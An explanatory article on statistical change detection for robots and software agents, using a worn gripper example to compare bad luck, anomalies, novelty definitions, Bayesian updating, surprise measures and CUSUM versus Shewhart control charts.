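# Telling a changed environment from noise and rare chance outcomes

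## What is the difference between a changed world and bad luck?

Change detection is the branch of statistics for deciding, from a stream of observations, whether the process producing them has changed. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists power networks, internet traffic and epidemics among its applications. Robots and software agents face the same problem when they choose actions with a stochastic model, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an action instead of predicting one outcome. Such a model allows for rare outcomes, so when one occurs, the agent can attribute it to chance and keep the model, or conclude that the model no longer fits and revise it. Revising after every piece of bad luck discards a good model, but an agent that never revises will keep acting on a bad one.

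A robot gripper picks parts out of a bin. Its model gives each grasp a 0.9 probability of success, regardless of earlier results. Then the rubber pads on its fingers wear, and nobody tells the robot that the true probability has fallen to 0.5. At some point three grasps fail in a row.

The numbers are invented but plausible. In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) trained a real robot arm on more than half a million grasps, until it succeeded 86% of the time on a set of six difficult objects. Moving the gripper 10 cm sideways cut that to 47%, although shifts of up to 5 cm had made no difference. Wear is also common. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) describes a project that ran between 6 and 14 robots at a time for several months. By the end, the grippers had worn so unevenly that they differed in shape.

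### Five explanations for three failures

The first explanation is bad luck. If the model is right, three given grasps all fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. But a sound gripper produces a run of three failures once in every 1,110 grasps on average, so a robot that makes a thousand grasps a day should have one every day or two.

Or there was an anomaly, a single odd event after which the world goes on as before. Perhaps one part in the bin had oil on it and the robot tried that part three times, but the next part is dry.

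The model may also have been wrong from the start. If the engineers estimated the 0.9 from a few dozen grasps of easy parts, the true rate could have been 0.5 all along. A fourth possibility is an abrupt, lasting change, such as a torn pad. The last is slow drift, in which the pads wear thin over weeks and the success rate falls gradually through 0.8 and 0.7.

Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, made some of the same distinctions for people choosing among six gambles whose odds changed suddenly from time to time. Risk is the luck that remains even for someone who knows the odds. Estimation uncertainty comes from not having learned the odds yet, and unexpected uncertainty comes from the sudden changes.

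The distinctions matter because the same surprise can call for opposite responses. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, people placed a shield to block the next shot from a cannon. In one condition, an extreme shot was an oddball with no bearing on where later shots would land, and participants did not move the shield in response. In the other, extreme shots came from a change in the cannon's aim, and participants moved the shield a long way. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* reports the same contrast, which was sharper among the people who predicted best.

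Whether the gripper failed because of bad luck or an oily part, the robot should carry on as before, so confusing the two does little harm. But if the robot deletes ordinary failures from its records as flukes, it will overestimate its success rate. If any of the other three explanations is right, 0.9 is the wrong number to plan with.

The three failures settle very little by themselves. A gripper that now succeeds half the time has a 0.125 probability of failing three times in a row, whether the pad tore a moment ago, wore down over weeks or never worked any better. Only the earlier record can separate these cases. A robot with 180 successes in its last 200 grasps can rule out that its gripper's success rate was 0.5 all along. A robot on its first day has no such record. If the pad wore down before the robot's first grasp, later grasps can't show whether the engineers' figure was always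 wrong or became wrong in the warehouse.

If oil makes every grasp fail, the anomaly of an oily part fits the three failures better than wear does, because it gives them a probability of 1. We can only tell the two explanations apart at the fourth grasp, which is on another part.

Some questions also can't be answered with any amount of data, because the rival descriptions predict exactly the same observations. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example. A bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a random reward. Suppose that one option's probability of giving a reward is redrawn before every step, as either 0 or 1 with equal chance. This describes a reward distribution that keeps changing, but the rewards are statistically identical to tosses of a fair coin, whose odds stay fixed.

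Worn gripper pads might hold any part with probability 0.5. Or they might always hold dry parts and always drop oily ones, with half the parts oily, in random order. A robot that cannot see oil can't distinguish these cases from its record of successes and failures. Liu and colleagues therefore define a stationary bandit by what the agent can experience. In a stationary bandit, the probabilities of the rewards depend on which actions the agent takes, not on when it takes them. Under this definition, two bandits that give the agent indistinguishable experiences are either both stationary or both nonstationary. If the oily parts came in batches, so that one oily part made the next more likely to be oily, successes and failures would cluster and the robot could detect the pattern.

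### What researchers call a novelty

Research on "open-world" AI, which studies agents in situations their designers did not foresee, uses the word "novelty" for what an agent should notice. The word has several definitions, which classify the gripper's case differently. *NovPhy* (2023) uses the definition from SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which defines a novelty as a situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. Worn pads violate the assumption that the gripper's success rate is 0.9, but three failures in a row do not, because the model allows for them.

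Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) distinguish outliers from novelties in *NovelCraft*, a dataset recorded in a modified version of the game Minecraft. An outlier is a rare event that the existing model expects now and then, while a novelty requires revising the model. By this test, a gripper that never worked well counts as a novelty to the robot, even though nothing in the world has changed.

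*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with a world model, a learned predictor of what the agent will observe after each action. It defines a novelty as a sudden, permanent change, arriving after training, in what the agent sees or in how the world responds. One-off errors of a sensor or a transition don't count. This definition excludes the oily part and, if we take "sudden" strictly, slow wear as well. The paper adds that a novelty may become apparent only after several actions, as with the torn pad, which has no noticeable effect until the robot grasps something.

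It is hard to say whether a change is a novelty if it makes no difference to the task, or whether a random sensor error is one if the world has stayed the same. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) opens with these questions and answers them by distinguishing three kinds of novelty. A world novelty is a state of the world sufficiently unlike everything the agent has experienced. An observation novelty is sensor input sufficiently unlike all the input the agent has received before. An agent novelty is an input that the agent itself fails to match to anything it knows.

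The harmless change then counts as a world novelty, and they call it "managed" because it hardly hurts performance. Their example is CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Reasonable changes to gravity or the strength of the push did not hurt an optimal agent that kept assuming the old values, but a steady sideways force did. The sensor error in an unchanged world is a "faux" novelty because only the observation is new.

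They also count a changed probability as a world novelty, even if no new object appears, provided that the description of the world includes probabilities. The worn gripper counts as a novelty only under this provision, because the wear changes how often grasps fail but not what a failed grasp looks like.

An agent can also overreact to a real change. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) describes a camera that someone knocks over, so that its picture is rotated from then on. The people in front of it are doing the same things as before. A program that keeps reporting new activities has detected a real change but misidentified it, which makes the rotation a "nuisance" novelty in Boult and colleagues' terms.

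Researchers disagree about whether a harmless change counts as a novelty. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. It counts a change as a novelty only if the goal stays the same and the change breaks an assumption behind a strategy that would otherwise have succeeded. A folder that becomes read-only is a novelty if the agent's strategy was to write there, and irrelevant otherwise. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) instead defines novelty as a difference between two environments, whatever any agent knows or wants. The reason is practical, because if novelty depended on an agent's past, two agents with different pasts could not face the same novelty, and nobody could compare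 them fairly. That is a good reason for someone designing a test, but for the robot at the bin, what matters is whether its own model has stopped working.

The definition that best suits the gripper combines permanence, from Zollicoffer and colleagues, with the need for revision, from Feeney and colleagues. A novelty is a lasting change that makes the agent's model wrong, and an anomaly is a single odd observation that leaves the world unchanged. Neither label describes how the observation looks. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model of cats. A dog is an anomaly because a different process produced it, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly bred kind is a novelty. The review drops the distinction because all three are improbable under the model and the methods for spotting them are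 essentially the same, but an agent needs it to choose between carrying on and revising its model.

People who train models on data streams call a change in the underlying rule concept drift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) distinguishes three patterns of drift and excludes one-off deviations. In abrupt drift, every observation after a certain moment follows the new rule. Incremental drift passes through intermediate stages, as when a gripper's pads wear thin. In gradual drift, the old and new rules alternate, with the new one applying more and more often, as when a loose pad slips out of place on some grasps and later on most.

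The two slower patterns, gradual and incremental drift, are hard to detect at first. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), an observation from the new source is easy to mistake for random noise early in a gradual drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) states that the intermediate stages of an incremental drift may not be statistically significant.

### False alarms, delay and the weight of one grasp

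Suppose the robot stops and calls a technician after a fixed number of failures in a row. That number is its threshold, the level a detector's statistic must reach before the detector raises an alarm. The change point is the moment when the success probability drops, and an alarm before then is a false alarm.

The opposite error is to miss a change that has happened. Because the robot keeps grasping, though, a change that it misses now it can still catch later, so the cost of missing takes the form of detection delay: the number of grasps between the change and the alarm. For an abrupt drop from 0.9 to 0.5, simple probability gives these averages:

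| Failures in a row needed for an alarm | Mean grasps to a false alarm, if the pads never wear | Mean grasps from wear to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 14 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 30 |

Each step up in the threshold makes false alarms about ten times rarer but roughly doubles the detection delay, so no setting minimizes both.

Counting consecutive failures is crude, because one success resets the count to zero. Four failures in five grasps can leave the robot with a count of two. A better measure weights every grasp by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome after the change divided by its probability before the change. For a failure this ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each failure multiplies the odds that the gripper has worn by 5. For a success it is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, so each success cuts those odds by almost half.

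The logarithm of the ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, turns the multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, a failure adds 1.609 and a success subtracts 0.588, so it takes nearly three successes to cancel one failure. CUSUM, a standard detector, works by adding up these numbers.

A sound gripper has nine successes for every failure, and together they outweigh it, so the average log-likelihood ratio per grasp is negative, at 0.1 × 1.609 − 0.9 × 0.588 = −0.368. After the wear, successes and failures are equally common, and the average becomes 0.5 × 1.609 − 0.5 × 0.588 = +0.511. Xie and colleagues explain that the average is negative before a change and positive after it whenever the two distributions differ.

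The positive average, 0.511 here, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old one. It measures how much evidence of the change each observation provides on average. Xie and colleagues plot a stream of normally distributed readings with standard deviation 1 whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1, a shift too small to see in the plot. Its KL divergence is 0.005, about a hundredth of the gripper's. Early in slow wear, when the success rate has slipped only from 0.9 to 0.88, the divergence is 0.002 per grasp. The robot would then need about 240 grasps to gather, on average, as much evidence as one grasp provides once the rate has reached 0.5.

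## How much does one surprising outcome prove?

If the gripper fails three times in a row, either its success rate is not 0.9 or it has had bad luck that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The statistician Ronald Fisher based significance tests on reasoning of this form. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) quotes him as writing that either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred or the theory is not true. Statisticians call this Fisher's disjunction. It is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

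An outcome's low probability under a model doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong, because every long record of outcomes has a low probability. Suppose that a working gripper makes 1,000 grasps and fails on 100 of them, the average number its model predicts. The probability of that exact sequence of successes and failures is 0.9⁹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹. An unbroken run of 1,000 successes is about 10⁹⁵ times more probable, but it is a better reason to suspect a fault, such as a sensor stuck on "success".

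Fisher's later remedy was to add up the probabilities of the observed result and every more extreme one. A sound gripper has about an even chance of failing 100 or more times in 1,000 grasps, so a record of 100 failures no longer looks suspicious. But "more extreme" depends on what is measured, and whoever chooses the measure already has an alternative explanation in mind. Many failures suggest wear, very few suggest a stuck sensor, and clustered failures suggest batches of oily parts.

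London's christening records show more boys than girls in 82 successive years. If each year were equally likely to favour either sex, this run would have a probability of 2⁻⁸², as would any other sequence of 82 yearly majorities. The run of boy-majority years is evidence against equal odds only because another hypothesis, that boys are slightly more common at birth, makes it likely.

Sober concludes in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that evidence is comparative. An observation can favour one hypothesis over another, but a hypothesis is not improbable just because the observation is improbable under it. The psychologist Jacob Cohen made a similar point with a parody: few Americans are members of Congress, this person is a member of Congress, so this person is probably not an American. *To P or not to P* (2013) defends Fisher, arguing that Cohen confused the sample with the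 population. The correct parallel is that either a rare event has occurred or this person is not a random draw from the American population. The reply supports that either-or statement, but we can't conclude that the person is probably not a random draw without knowing how likely it was that someone picked a politician on purpose.

### Surprise needs a credible alternative

Under the definition of surprise that the philosopher Paul Horwich gave in 1982, an improbable event is surprising only if some other account of the circumstances, not itself wildly improbable, would make the event likely. Baras illustrates the idea in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* with two dice, each rolled ten times. One lands 1642346124 and the other 5555555555. A fair die has about a 1 in 60 million chance of producing each sequence, but only the fives make us suspect that the die is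 unfair.

Suppose we initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the die was loaded to always land on five. After ten fives in a row, the odds are about 60 to 1 that it is loaded. Baras objects that anyone can invent an explanation for the other sequence too, such as a magician who controls the die and happens to like 1642346124. Horwich therefore considers only alternative explanations that had a non-negligible probability from the start. The arithmetic supports this restriction. If we give magicians with a favourite sequence a total probability of 1 in 1,000 and spread it evenly over all 60 million sequences, each magician's share is tiny. Seeing 1642346124 raises the probability of the magician who likes it to about 1 in 1,000, which is no higher than the probability we gave to magicians overall before the rolls.

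Two earlier critics, George Schlesinger and David Harker, raised a different objection to the definition. They argued that ten fives would still surprise us, perhaps more than ever, even if we had proved the die fair. Baras answers that they are describing a feeling, and that someone who knows the die is fair should attribute the fives to chance, however astonished they are. Baras and Na'aman later argued in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that the feeling depends on what matters to a person as well as what they expected, so probabilities alone cannot account for it.

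Baras's own objection is that Horwich's restriction makes surprise redundant. If an alternative has a prior probability of 0.01 and makes the event 90% likely, and the event had an overall probability of 0.01, Bayes' theorem raises the alternative's probability to 0.9 without any mention of surprise. This is a problem for philosophers who use surprise as an independent reason to seek an explanation, but not for the robot, which only needs the probability that its pads have worn. The die that lands 3535353535 is more troubling for a robot, because the sequence seems to need an explanation although nobody has a good one ready. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of an explanation that the robot has never considered.

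### Three failures by Bayes' rule

For the gripper, we need to know how likely wear was before the failures began. Suppose the robot's earlier record gives a probability of 1/1000 that the pads are worn and the success rate is now 0.5. The odds of wear are then 1 to 999. Each failure multiplies these odds by 5, so three failures raise them to 125 to 999, a probability of about 11%. Bad luck is still about eight times as likely as wear. A fourth failure raises the probability of wear to 38%, and a fifth raises it to 76%.

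The starting probability, or base rate, matters as much as the failures:

| Probability of wear beforehand | After 3 failures | After 4 failures | After 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 56% | 86% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 38% | 76% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 6% | 24% |

Three failures are therefore good evidence of wear in a gripper with old pads and poor evidence in one with new pads. The 0.001 probability of three failures in a sound gripper is easily mistaken for the probability that the gripper is sound after three failures, which is 89% in the middle row.

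One more grasp can raise or lower the 11%. If the robot succeeds after three failures, the figure falls to about 6.5%. Change detectors, the subject of the next section, add up such weak evidence over many observations.

### Checking after every grasp

Significance tests also produce more false alarms the more often a robot repeats them. If steps are independent, a test that fires by chance once in 1,000 steps on average has a 63% chance of firing at least once in the first 1,000. Fisher described a common practice of treating a result as significant if chance would produce it no more than once in twenty trials. A robot that ran such a test on each of 1,000 grasps a day would get about 50 false alarms a day.

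The rule "stop after three failures in a row" is a test of this kind. The average waits given earlier, 1,110 grasps in a sound gripper and 14 in a worn one, follow from a short calculation. To get three failures in a row, the robot must first get two in a row and then fail again. If the next grasp succeeds, the count starts over. The average wait for a run of a given length is therefore found by adding one grasp to the average wait for a run one failure shorter, then dividing the sum by the probability of failure. In a sound gripper the average wait is 10 grasps for one failure, (10 + 1)/0.1 = 110 for two in a row and (110 + 1)/0.1 = 1,110 for three.

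By these figures, a worn gripper triggers the rule about 80 times sooner than a sound one, but most alarms can still be false because most grippers are sound most of the time. If pads last 100,000 grasps on average, the robot will have about 90 false alarms for each worn pad. If they last only 1,000 grasps, about half of the alarms will be genuine.

Frequent checking does not invalidate the 11% in the table, as long as the starting probability accounts for everything the robot saw before the run. But it is misleading to pick the three failures out of a long record and judge them as if the robot had made no other grasps.

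### Outcomes that the model rules out

Some planning programs use a deterministic model, which predicts a single outcome for each action. If the model predicts that the gripper always lifts the part, one dropped part refutes it. *Random Variables aren't Random* (2025) explains that an outcome outside the range a hypothesis allows refutes it by deduction, while a rare outcome within that range refutes it only if we also assume that exceptionally rare outcomes don't occur. People rely on this assumption whenever they board an aeroplane. A robot that makes a thousand grasps a day can't rely on it, because it should expect a one-in-a-thousand outcome about once a day.

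*A logical framework for data-driven reasoning* (2024) notes that many statisticians reject the assumption. Without it, no finite record can strictly refute a model that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, including the gripper's.

An outcome that is impossible under a model proves the model wrong, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a novelty or an anomaly. For example, if a gripper fails to lift one oily part, that refutes the claim that it always lifts what it grasps, even though the gripper has not changed. The claim was false from the beginning, and it may still be accurate enough for the next thousand parts.

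Sensor noise removes the certainty as well. Suppose a touch sensor detects whether the gripper is holding a part and gives the wrong reading once in 100 grasps. Under the model, a dropped part is still impossible, but an "empty" reading now has a probability of 0.01. If the gripper had broken and dropped everything, that reading would have a probability of 0.99. The likelihood ratio is therefore 99, whereas without noise it was infinite. If the prior probability of a break was 1/1000, one "empty" reading raises it to only 9%.

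A second "empty" reading raises the probability to 91%, but only if the sensor's errors are independent. If dirt on the sensor caused the first error, it will probably cause a second, so the extra reading adds little evidence.

### Three measures of surprise

Researchers have proposed many ways to quantify surprise so that a machine can react to it. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions. Three of them show most clearly what an agent can and can't learn from one outcome.

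Shannon surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the outcome. In base 2, it is measured in bits, and an outcome with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit. Bayesian surprise measures how far the outcome changes the agent's beliefs. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi) defines it as the KL divergence of the agent's beliefs after the observation from its beliefs before. Bayes-factor surprise comes from *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019). It is the probability that the outcome would have if the environment had just changed, divided by its probability under the agent's current belief.

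The table applies all three to a robot that starts with a 1/1000 probability that its pads are worn. The last row adds a camera glitch that happens once in 1,000 grasps, whether or not the pads are worn.

| Outcome | Shannon surprise (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Bayes-factor surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first grasp | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0.56 |
| Failure on the first grasp | 3.3 | 0.006 | 5.0 |
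| Fifth failure in a row | 2.0 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| Camera glitch | 10.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The glitch has the highest Shannon surprise of any outcome in the table, but it is not evidence of wear. Itti and Baldi make this objection to outlier detectors, which flag whatever is improbable under the best current model. If an outcome is just as improbable under the alternative model, it doesn't help choose between the two.

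The fifth failure has by far the greatest Bayesian surprise because it moves the probability of wear from 38% to 76%. Its Bayes-factor surprise is lower than the first failure's because by then the robot already considers failure fairly likely. Bayes-factor surprise measures only the new evidence for a change, relative to what the agent already believes.

Liakoni and colleagues show how an agent should use this number, given the hazard rate *p*, which is the probability that a change occurs at the next step. If *S* is the Bayes-factor surprise and *m* = *p*/(1 − *p*), exact Bayesian inference gives a weight of *mS*/(1 + *mS*) to starting afresh from the new observation, and the remaining weight to the old belief, updated in the usual way. How much the agent should forget after one surprise therefore depends heavily on how often it expects the world to change. After a failure with a surprise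 of 5, the fresh start gets a weight of only 0.5% if the hazard rate is 1/1000, but 36% if it is 1/10.

Shannon surprise is sometimes a good enough substitute for Bayes-factor surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the two measures rank observations in the same order whenever all outcomes would be equally probable after a change. This holds for the gripper's successes and failures, as the first three rows of the table show. The rankings differ only when an outcome, such as the glitch, is rare both before and after the change.

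Bayesian surprise has a different weakness. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that the measure shrinks as beliefs become more certain. A robot that assumes its success rate is fixed, and has succeeded in 180 of 200 grasps, lowers its estimate of that rate from 0.900 to 0.896 after a failure. After 1,800 successes in 2,000 grasps, a failure hardly changes the estimate. Bayesian surprise has still been useful as the basis for Zollicoffer and colleagues' novelty detector for world models.

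Itti and Baldi also tested Bayesian surprise on people. They recorded where eight volunteers looked while watching video clips, and 72% of the eye movements went to places more surprising than average. Their measure predicted these movements nearly 20% better than the next best one, which was based on outliers. A blinking light remained an outlier for as long as it blinked, but by their measure it was surprising only for a moment.

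### The noisy television

When designers of learning agents tried to make them curious, they ran into the difference between rare outcomes and informative ones. A curious agent gets a reward for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, on the assumption that it can learn something there. This can work well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone, with no reward for winning, and one discovered 11 levels of the video game *Super Mario Bros*.

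A television showing random static never becomes predictable, so a curious agent may watch it forever. Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment by putting a television in a nine-room virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent also received a reward for finding the goal in the farthest room. It learned far more slowly with the television present, although in long runs it sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

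A better model would not solve the problem. Burda and colleagues explain that even with a perfect model, the average reward equals the entropy of the outcomes, which is their average Shannon surprise. That is 0.47 bits per grasp for a sound gripper and 1 bit for a worn one. A robot that sought out prediction errors would keep choosing worn pads long after it had learned exactly how often they fail.

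Researchers describe the agent's mistake as confusing two kinds of uncertainty. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Even if the robot knows that its success rate is 0.9, it has aleatoric uncertainty about whether its next grasp will succeed. If it doesn't know whether the rate is still 0.9, that uncertainty is epistemic.

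One remedy is to estimate how much of the prediction error is noise and subtract it, as in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) instead reward the agent for improving its predictions. A second network estimates the error that the previous version of the agent's model would have made, and the reward is that estimate minus the current model's error. Static produces no lasting reward because the model never gets better at predicting it. In noisy mazes and Atari games, their agents outperformed agents using earlier methods.

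This reward suits an agent exploring a fixed world. After a change, the current error jumps above the old one, so the reward first turns negative and becomes positive only once the model starts to adapt. An agent that only maximized this reward might therefore avoid the place that had changed.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the agent's equipment. If oily parts slip and dry ones don't, a robot with a camera good enough to see oil could predict grasps that look like chance to a robot without one. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues that a richer model can often explain what a simpler one treats as noise, though not processes such as radioactive decay, which physical law makes random. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) therefore recommends calling uncertainty reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data or an additional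 sensor. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) blames the two-way division for confusion and proposes dropping it and starting from the decision the agent has to make.

Ignorance cannot always be reduced, as the title of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) indicates. For example, a robot whose pads were already worn at its first grasp can never learn from further grasps whether the engineers' figure was right when the pads were new.

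## How do change detectors add up weak evidence?

The earliest change detectors didn't add up evidence. *Shewhart, Walter Andrew*, in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography (2008), describes how the Western Electric Company, a maker of telephone equipment, learned around 1920 that it could make a manufacturing process more erratic by repeatedly correcting it. Suppose a machine cuts one part slightly too long by chance, and a worker resets the machine to cut shorter. The next part then has its own chance error plus a needless correction for the previous one. If a worker does this after every part, the variance of the lengths doubles. The company asked the physicist Walter Shewhart how to tell when a process needed correcting.

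### Shewhart's chart: judging each point alone

Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924 to tell a change from noise. It plots measurements in the order they were taken, with a line at the usual average and a limit on either side, normally three standard deviations away. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a cause.

Shewhart's 1931 book, *Economic Control of Quality*, gives a year of inspection results for two types of telephone apparatus, each with an average of about 1% defective. In May inspectors rejected 15 of 498 items of the first type, and in February they rejected 3 of 99 items of the second. Both rates are about 3%, but only the first fell outside its control limits. The factory inspected fewer items of the second type, so chance alone moved its monthly percentage more.

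Shewhart thought only experience could justify a choice of limits. For about thirty telephone parts, engineers looked for a cause when a month's figure fell outside the limits, and removed the causes they found. The average share of defective parts fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926. Shewhart concedes that this evidence is one-sided, because it doesn't rule out causes worth finding for points inside the limits.

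A chart that checks each reading separately against fixed limits is slow to detect a small, lasting change. If readings follow a normal distribution, limits at three standard deviations from the mean give a false alarm once in 370 readings on average. After the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average wait for an alarm is still 353 readings. Each reading is only slightly more likely to cross a limit than before, and the chart does not use the evidence that the readings are slightly too high on average. Xie and colleagues call this "information loss".

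Shewhart later suggested treating seven consecutive points on the same side of the average as a warning. Such rules let the chart take some earlier points into account, but *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, says they also make false alarms much more frequent.

A robot gripper that judges each grasp alone can either raise an alarm at every failure, which means a false alarm every ten grasps, or never raise one. It could instead plot the number of failures in each batch of 50 grasps, but then it couldn't react until the batch was finished.

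### CUSUM: the best case for a change so far

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of later work on the theory, presents it as a test of the hypothesis that the change occurred at some particular time against the hypothesis that it never occurs.

Suppose that the robot has seen *n* grasps and considers the hypothesis that the pads wore out just before grasp *k*. Under this hypothesis, the first *k* − 1 outcomes have their old probabilities and the rest have their new ones. If the pads never wore out, all *n* outcomes have their old probabilities. When we divide the probability of the whole record under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, the first *k* − 1 factors cancel. What remains is the product of the likelihood ratios from grasp *k* onwards. Its logarithm is a sum of log-likelihood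 ratios, written ℓ:

ℓₖ + ℓₖ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ

The robot doesn't know *k*, so it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate of the change point, which is the value of *k* that makes this sum largest. The sum at that value measures the strongest evidence for a change at any *k*.

This seems to require the robot to recalculate *n* sums after each grasp, but one number is enough. A new outcome adds the same ℓ to every sum that began earlier, so whichever sum was largest stays ahead of the others. The only new candidate is a sum that begins with the latest grasp, which is the same as starting from zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, also include the possibility that no change has happened yet, which contributes a sum of zero. If *W* is the largest sum, the rule for updating it after each grasp is:

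*W* ← max(0, *W* + ℓ)

The robot raises an alarm when *W* reaches the threshold. For the gripper, a failure adds 1.609 and a success subtracts 0.588, as before. Let the threshold be 6.9, and suppose that the robot records this sequence of successes (S) and failures (F):

| Grasp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | S | F | S | F | F | S | F | F | F |
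| Sum without resets | −0.59 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 2.04 | 3.65 | 3.06 | 4.67 | 6.28 | 7.89 |
| CUSUM, *W* | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 2.63 | 4.24 | 3.65 | 5.26 | 6.87 | 8.48 |

The first success would take *W* to −0.588, so the rule resets it to 0. After that, *W* rises with each failure and falls a little with each success. After eight grasps it stands at 6.87, just below the threshold, and the ninth grasp raises the alarm. A rule that required four failures in a row would not have raised an alarm by then.

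### What the reset does

The reset changes *W* by only 0.588 in this short trace, but it matters much more over a long record. A sound gripper's sum falls by 0.368 per grasp on average, so without resets it would be about −368 after 1,000 grasps. If the pads then wore out, the sum would rise by only 0.511 per grasp and take about 720 more grasps to return to zero.

Those 1,000 grasps are good evidence that the pads were sound at the time, but they provide no evidence about whether the pads have worn out since. The robot discards evidence about that earlier period by resetting the sum. The statistic *W* therefore equals the running sum without resets minus its lowest value so far, including its starting value of zero.

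The reset also gives a rough estimate of when the change happened. Bourazas (2026), in the lecture course *Statistical Process Control*, places the change immediately after the last zero, which in the trace means just before grasp 2. This estimate can be far off. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with seven readings from a process with a mean of 50, followed by eight after the mean rose by more than one standard deviation. No reading crossed Shewhart's limits, while CUSUM raised an alarm at the twelfth reading. But the last zero was the first reading, so the estimated change point was the second reading instead of the eighth.

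The gripper's record is just as unclear about when the trouble began. The record is 4,823 times as probable if wear set in just before grasp 2 as it is with no wear at all, and 2,679 times as probable if the gripper was bad from the start. These two explanations differ only in how probable they make the first success, so the nine grasps give little evidence for distinguishing a gripper that wore out from one that was bad from the start.

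An alarm doesn't rule out an anomaly either. If the robot tries one oily part three times and fails each time, *W* rises from 0 to 4.83, and nine successes on dry parts bring it back to 0. If it tries the same part five times and fails all five, *W* reaches 8.05 and triggers an alarm. CUSUM compares only a sound gripper with a worn one, so it can't attribute the failures to oil. The threshold filters out short anomalies only because they end before *W* reaches it.

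The camera glitch causes no such trouble. It is equally likely with sound and worn pads, so it leaves *W* unchanged.

### When a sum beats a single point

If readings are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and their mean may rise from 0 to *d*, the log-likelihood ratio for a reading *x* is *d*(*x* − *d*/2). Quality engineers usually drop the factor *d*, add up *x* − *d*/2, and adjust the threshold to match. The sum rises when a reading is above *d*/2, the midpoint between the old and new means, and falls when it is below.

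*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares Shewhart's chart with a pair of CUSUMs that watch for a shift of one standard deviation, one for rises and one for falls. The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart's chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
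| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects the smaller shifts much sooner, even though it gives fewer false alarms. For shifts of three standard deviations or more, Shewhart's chart is slightly faster, because one extreme reading is enough to trigger it, while this CUSUM usually needs at least two. Engineers often run both charts together. Bourazas shows that Shewhart's chart is equivalent to a CUSUM that subtracts 3 from every reading and has a threshold of zero. Subtracting 3 is the right choice for detecting a shift of six standard deviations.

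*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares CUSUM and Shewhart charts on real escalator maintenance records. By the 16th observation, the CUSUM had passed a level that would give a false alarm only about once in 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart never raised an alarm, even with limits that allowed a false alarm every 50 observations. The records showed a run of shorter repairs and shorter times between faults, but no extreme values.

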